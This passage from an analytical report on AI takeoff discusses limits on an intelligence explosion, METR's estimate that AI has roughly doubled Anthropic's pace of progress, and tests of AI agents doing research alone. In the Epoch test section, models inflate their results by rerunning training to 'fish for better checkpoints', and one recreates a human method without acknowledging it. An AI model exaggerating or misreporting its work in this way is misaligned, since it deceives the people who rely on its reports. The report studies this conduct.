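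凤凰网's translation adds that OpenAI wants to define the limit by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity. One advantage of this measure is that companies already use it.

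However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes an AI powerful. Further training can teach a model to solve harder problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could also run more copies of the model, which would not change its perplexity. In the same interview, Altman described ten thousand AI agents working together on a problem as a new dimension of scaling. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not block the route to superintelligence through large groups of AGIs. Altman said the limit would also involve safety tests, and that it would not be the only solution.

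Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model could fully automate AI research and the company had not yet specified adequate safeguards. The same applied if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and a halt at one company would not stop the others. The main AI laws passed by the end of 2025, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require large developers to assess and manage serious risks but do not limit how fast AI may improve.

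Ben Horowitz, one of the podcast's hosts, said no company could stop alone and every laboratory in the world would have to act together. He also said Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him the company had stepped back from recursive self-improvement because its existing methods were already producing so much value. Altman said OpenAI was discussing its proposal with other laboratories, and he was fairly optimistic about an agreement.

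If only one company obeyed a limit, the delay would probably last about as long as its lead over the next developer. If only American companies obeyed one, the delay might last several months, since Chinese models were about four months behind on one benchmark index in August. A binding agreement between governments could last much longer. Governments could cap the computing used for training and check compliance by tracking chips, which only a few factories can make. Research on algorithms would be harder to police because much of it needs few chips and leaves little physical evidence. Any improvement in algorithms during a pause would make AI advance faster if the agreement collapsed.

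### Months, years or decades

These are rough estimates of how much each limit would add to a takeoff that would otherwise take one to three years.

| Limit | Likely delay to superintelligence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Months to about five years | Shorter if AI learns enough from small tests; longer if the supply of chips grows more slowly |
| Tasks without checkable answers | Two to four years for most office work, perhaps decades in fields with slow feedback | A method that lets AI learn from few examples |
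| New chip plants and power stations | Two to five years for each round of construction | Decades if progress needs far more chips and investment stalls |
| Drug trials, regulation and slow adoption | Usually months, though the effect on the economy could take decades | Years if AI has to learn from practice in the real world |
| A limit that one company or country adopts | Months | The size of its lead over competitors |
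| An international agreement that governments enforce | As long as it lasts, possibly decades | Secret research, or a government that withdraws |

The delays can overlap, because companies can build power stations, collect data and improve software at the same time. If new chips take four years and better training data takes three, the total wait is closer to four years than to seven. A takeoff of decades would therefore probably need either one very long delay or a series of obstacles that each appeared only after AI had overcome the previous one. Of the limits discussed here, only an enforced agreement could stop the transition entirely while people still knew how to continue it.

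## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

If the argument for an intelligence explosion is right, progress should speed up before human-level AGI arrives, as AI does a growing share of AI research. By late 2026 this seemed to be happening. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. But when researchers gave AI agents whole research projects to do alone, the agents handled the engineering well but did poor research.

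### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the METR staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

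Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
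| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at about twice the earlier pace. This estimate covers only tasks with clear goals and checkable results. METR is uncertain how far it applies to other work.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

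The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found an earlier speedup in its index when developers introduced reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline starts about six months before the first reasoning model came out, so it includes some of the slower period. But reasoning models were common well before October 2025, so they can't easily explain why progress sped up again after that.

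METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, a useful but not dramatic gain, instead of the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

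Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

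One reason to trust METR's judgement is that the result surprised its team, and people are less likely to read too much into ambiguous evidence when it contradicts what they believed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

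There are also reasons for caution. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors like rapid progress, but a company that mainly wanted to impress them would have had little reason to remove the most persuasive evidence.

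The scores of newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it difficult to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from public models alone.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

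Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs have grown no faster than usual, better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and a company's research effort is the square root of the product of its labour and its computing power for experiments. If that computing power has grown only at its usual rate, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour, and improving them three times as fast takes nine times as much. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of four to nine times as much labour.

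Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced a similar estimate, about twelvefold.

The match is less impressive than it looks. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A tenfold speed-up would also require that the work AI could not speed up took no more than a tenth of a researcher's former working time, even if AI did everything else instantly. Choosing experiments and interpreting the results probably take more than that.

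Tadepalli noted that METR did not rule out that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much computing power for experiments as they would have had under the old trend, algorithms could improve 2.5 times as fast with about three times the labour, rather than six times.

If labour replaced computing power as poorly as in the pessimistic example, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour alone would only double research effort, which is less than the 2.5-fold increase Cotra's model requires. So if METR is right about the acceleration, either Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments or labour can replace experiments more easily than in that example.

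### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The pace of progress only doubled, so most of the extra code must have helped research much less than the code engineers used to write.

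One reason is that people ask for more of something when it takes less effort to get. An engineer who once wrote a single program to test an idea can now ask for twenty, along with charts and tools that nobody would have spent an afternoon making before. All of this may be useful, but it is not twenty times as useful as the first program.

Research also includes work other than coding. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, doubts that more code means proportionally more research. In a discussion of his analysis, one participant supposed that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If writing code took no time, the researcher could spend all day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase in code does not fit those assumptions. Either extra code can replace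 much of the other work, for example when a researcher tries every option instead of thinking about which is best, or a lot of the code has little value.

OpenAI similarly reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. It warned that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

Anthropic's other figure, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, comes closer to measuring research. It is an estimate of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads rather than assists with. Claude led, under human supervision, 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

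This method lets Anthropic rate far more work than people could read, but Claude models were judging Claude's contribution, and a model that overrates its own work would make the share too high. The bias would affect the trend less if it was the same in both months, and a modest change in bias could not explain an increase from under 1% to 26%. The figure also does not measure how important the work was. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people still made nearly every decision that determined how good the next model would be.

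Two measurements are too few for a forecast. A straight line through them puts the share of work Claude leads at about 50% in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep growing by the same factor instead, the share reaches 92% by then. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, is slower than the 92% projection. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

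### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded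 that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the twofold threshold with the models it had on 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

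Cotra thinks the observed acceleration was already enough. Anthropic's more cautious position is defensible, because its policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained pace before it, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If the fastest stretch was 20% quicker than that period's average, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to 1.6. But the declaration gives outsiders little new evidence, since they can't examine the forecasts behind it. It mainly shows that Anthropic's management expects AI to at least double the pace soon, if it hasn't already.

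### Can AI do a research project alone?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent something useful for AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

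On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and left out gains from repeating runs. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their notes show they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the method will look like an improvement. A company that used such an agent would need people to check everything it reported,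 which would use up some of the time it saved.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to recreate the method but gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original result, so the difficulty was in making a known idea work as well as in coming up with it.

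Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less structured kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use each and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

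The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help. Of the eleven people who had helped plan the test and answered a question about this, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

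The failures came mostly from poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

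If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research, and this weakness might disappear quickly. But both papers were poor, so the AI reviewers may just reject every paper.

The test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model.

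AI agents do much better on tasks where they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which AI beat human experts at such tasks, including making small language models train faster. How much this speeds up AI research depends on what share of AI development consists of improving known scores, and they say they do not know that share.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. A researcher who chooses the question and notices dead ends can benefit greatly from an agent that handles the engineering. METR itself concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The two tests also used models from before the autumn, while METR saw data on newer, unreleased ones. But the tests are evidence against a very large speed-up in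 research labour, because AI did worst at the judgement that people would still have to supply.

### How far is AI from human level?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known general measure of AI progress. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier. At the previous pace, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months. This faster gain is consistent with METR's estimate, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a new trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score soon afterward.

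The index has no point that marks human level, so it can measure the pace of progress but not the remaining distance. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach perfect scores, and METR found that this was increasingly happening with the benchmarks Anthropic uses. METR's next update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they quickly improve.

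The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, compares AI agents directly with human professionals on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

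The odds of success therefore rose 27-fold in thirteen months. If they kept growing at that rate, AI would reach a 90% success rate around September 2027. The remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI can already do, in which case progress will slow. But AI does not need a 100% success rate to match people, because a second freelancer would not equal the original on every project either.

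Freelance projects are also easier for AI than most jobs because they come with a written brief and end with a finished product. The worker does not need to know a company's history or decide what is worth doing. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, which depends more on knowledge and judgement of this kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task.

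Epoch AI graded the results by hand against that standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses in older models. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of Claude to rate its own contribution.

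Even with an average of 82%, if every piece of work falls short, a person still has to correct all of it. The employer then saves some time but still needs the employee. The last 18 points could also be worth more than the first 82, if they make the work reliable enough to use unchecked.

### Has AI begun to redesign itself?

In December 2025, a sceptic could object that no AI had ever redesigned itself in a way that made its next redesign come faster, even though the argument for a fast takeoff centres on this happening.

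Programs that rewrite themselves existed by 2026. Kirgis and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents alter their own code and the system keeps the versions that score better on programming tests. But parts of the search process stay fixed, and changing an agent's code tends to stop producing improvements if the underlying language model stays the same.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had run the later stage of training for a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief instruction to find suitable settings, choose the chips and run the training. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But running a training process is a much smaller achievement than inventing a better one, and Luna is not a more capable successor to Sol. OpenAI's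 *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The 2026 evidence therefore answers only part of the objection. If METR is right, AI now makes developing its successors much faster, which was not clear a year earlier. People still choose the direction of the research, so AI is not redesigning itself in the sense Loosemore and Goertzel meant. Their argument does not strictly depend on AI redesigning itself, though, because people and AI working together could also sustain an acceleration.

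It is less certain that the process has begun to accelerate itself. A company that doubled its pace and stayed there would have faster exponential growth, but no explosion. Cotra reasons that even holding the doubled pace requires AI to contribute more and more. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

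A rough test is Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires research productivity to rise 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For Opus 4.8, the condition required about a tenfold speed-up, which is also Cotra's estimate for October. But Anthropic's researchers were probably using better models by then, and if those models scored five points higher, the condition would require a nineteenfold speed-up. On these figures, AI was contributing far more than a year earlier, but not enough for an intelligence explosion on existing chips and staff. The estimated and required speed-ups are both uncertain enough that AI may in fact have met the condition. Repeated assessments would be more informative, because self-sustaining acceleration should push METR's ratio well above two during 2027.
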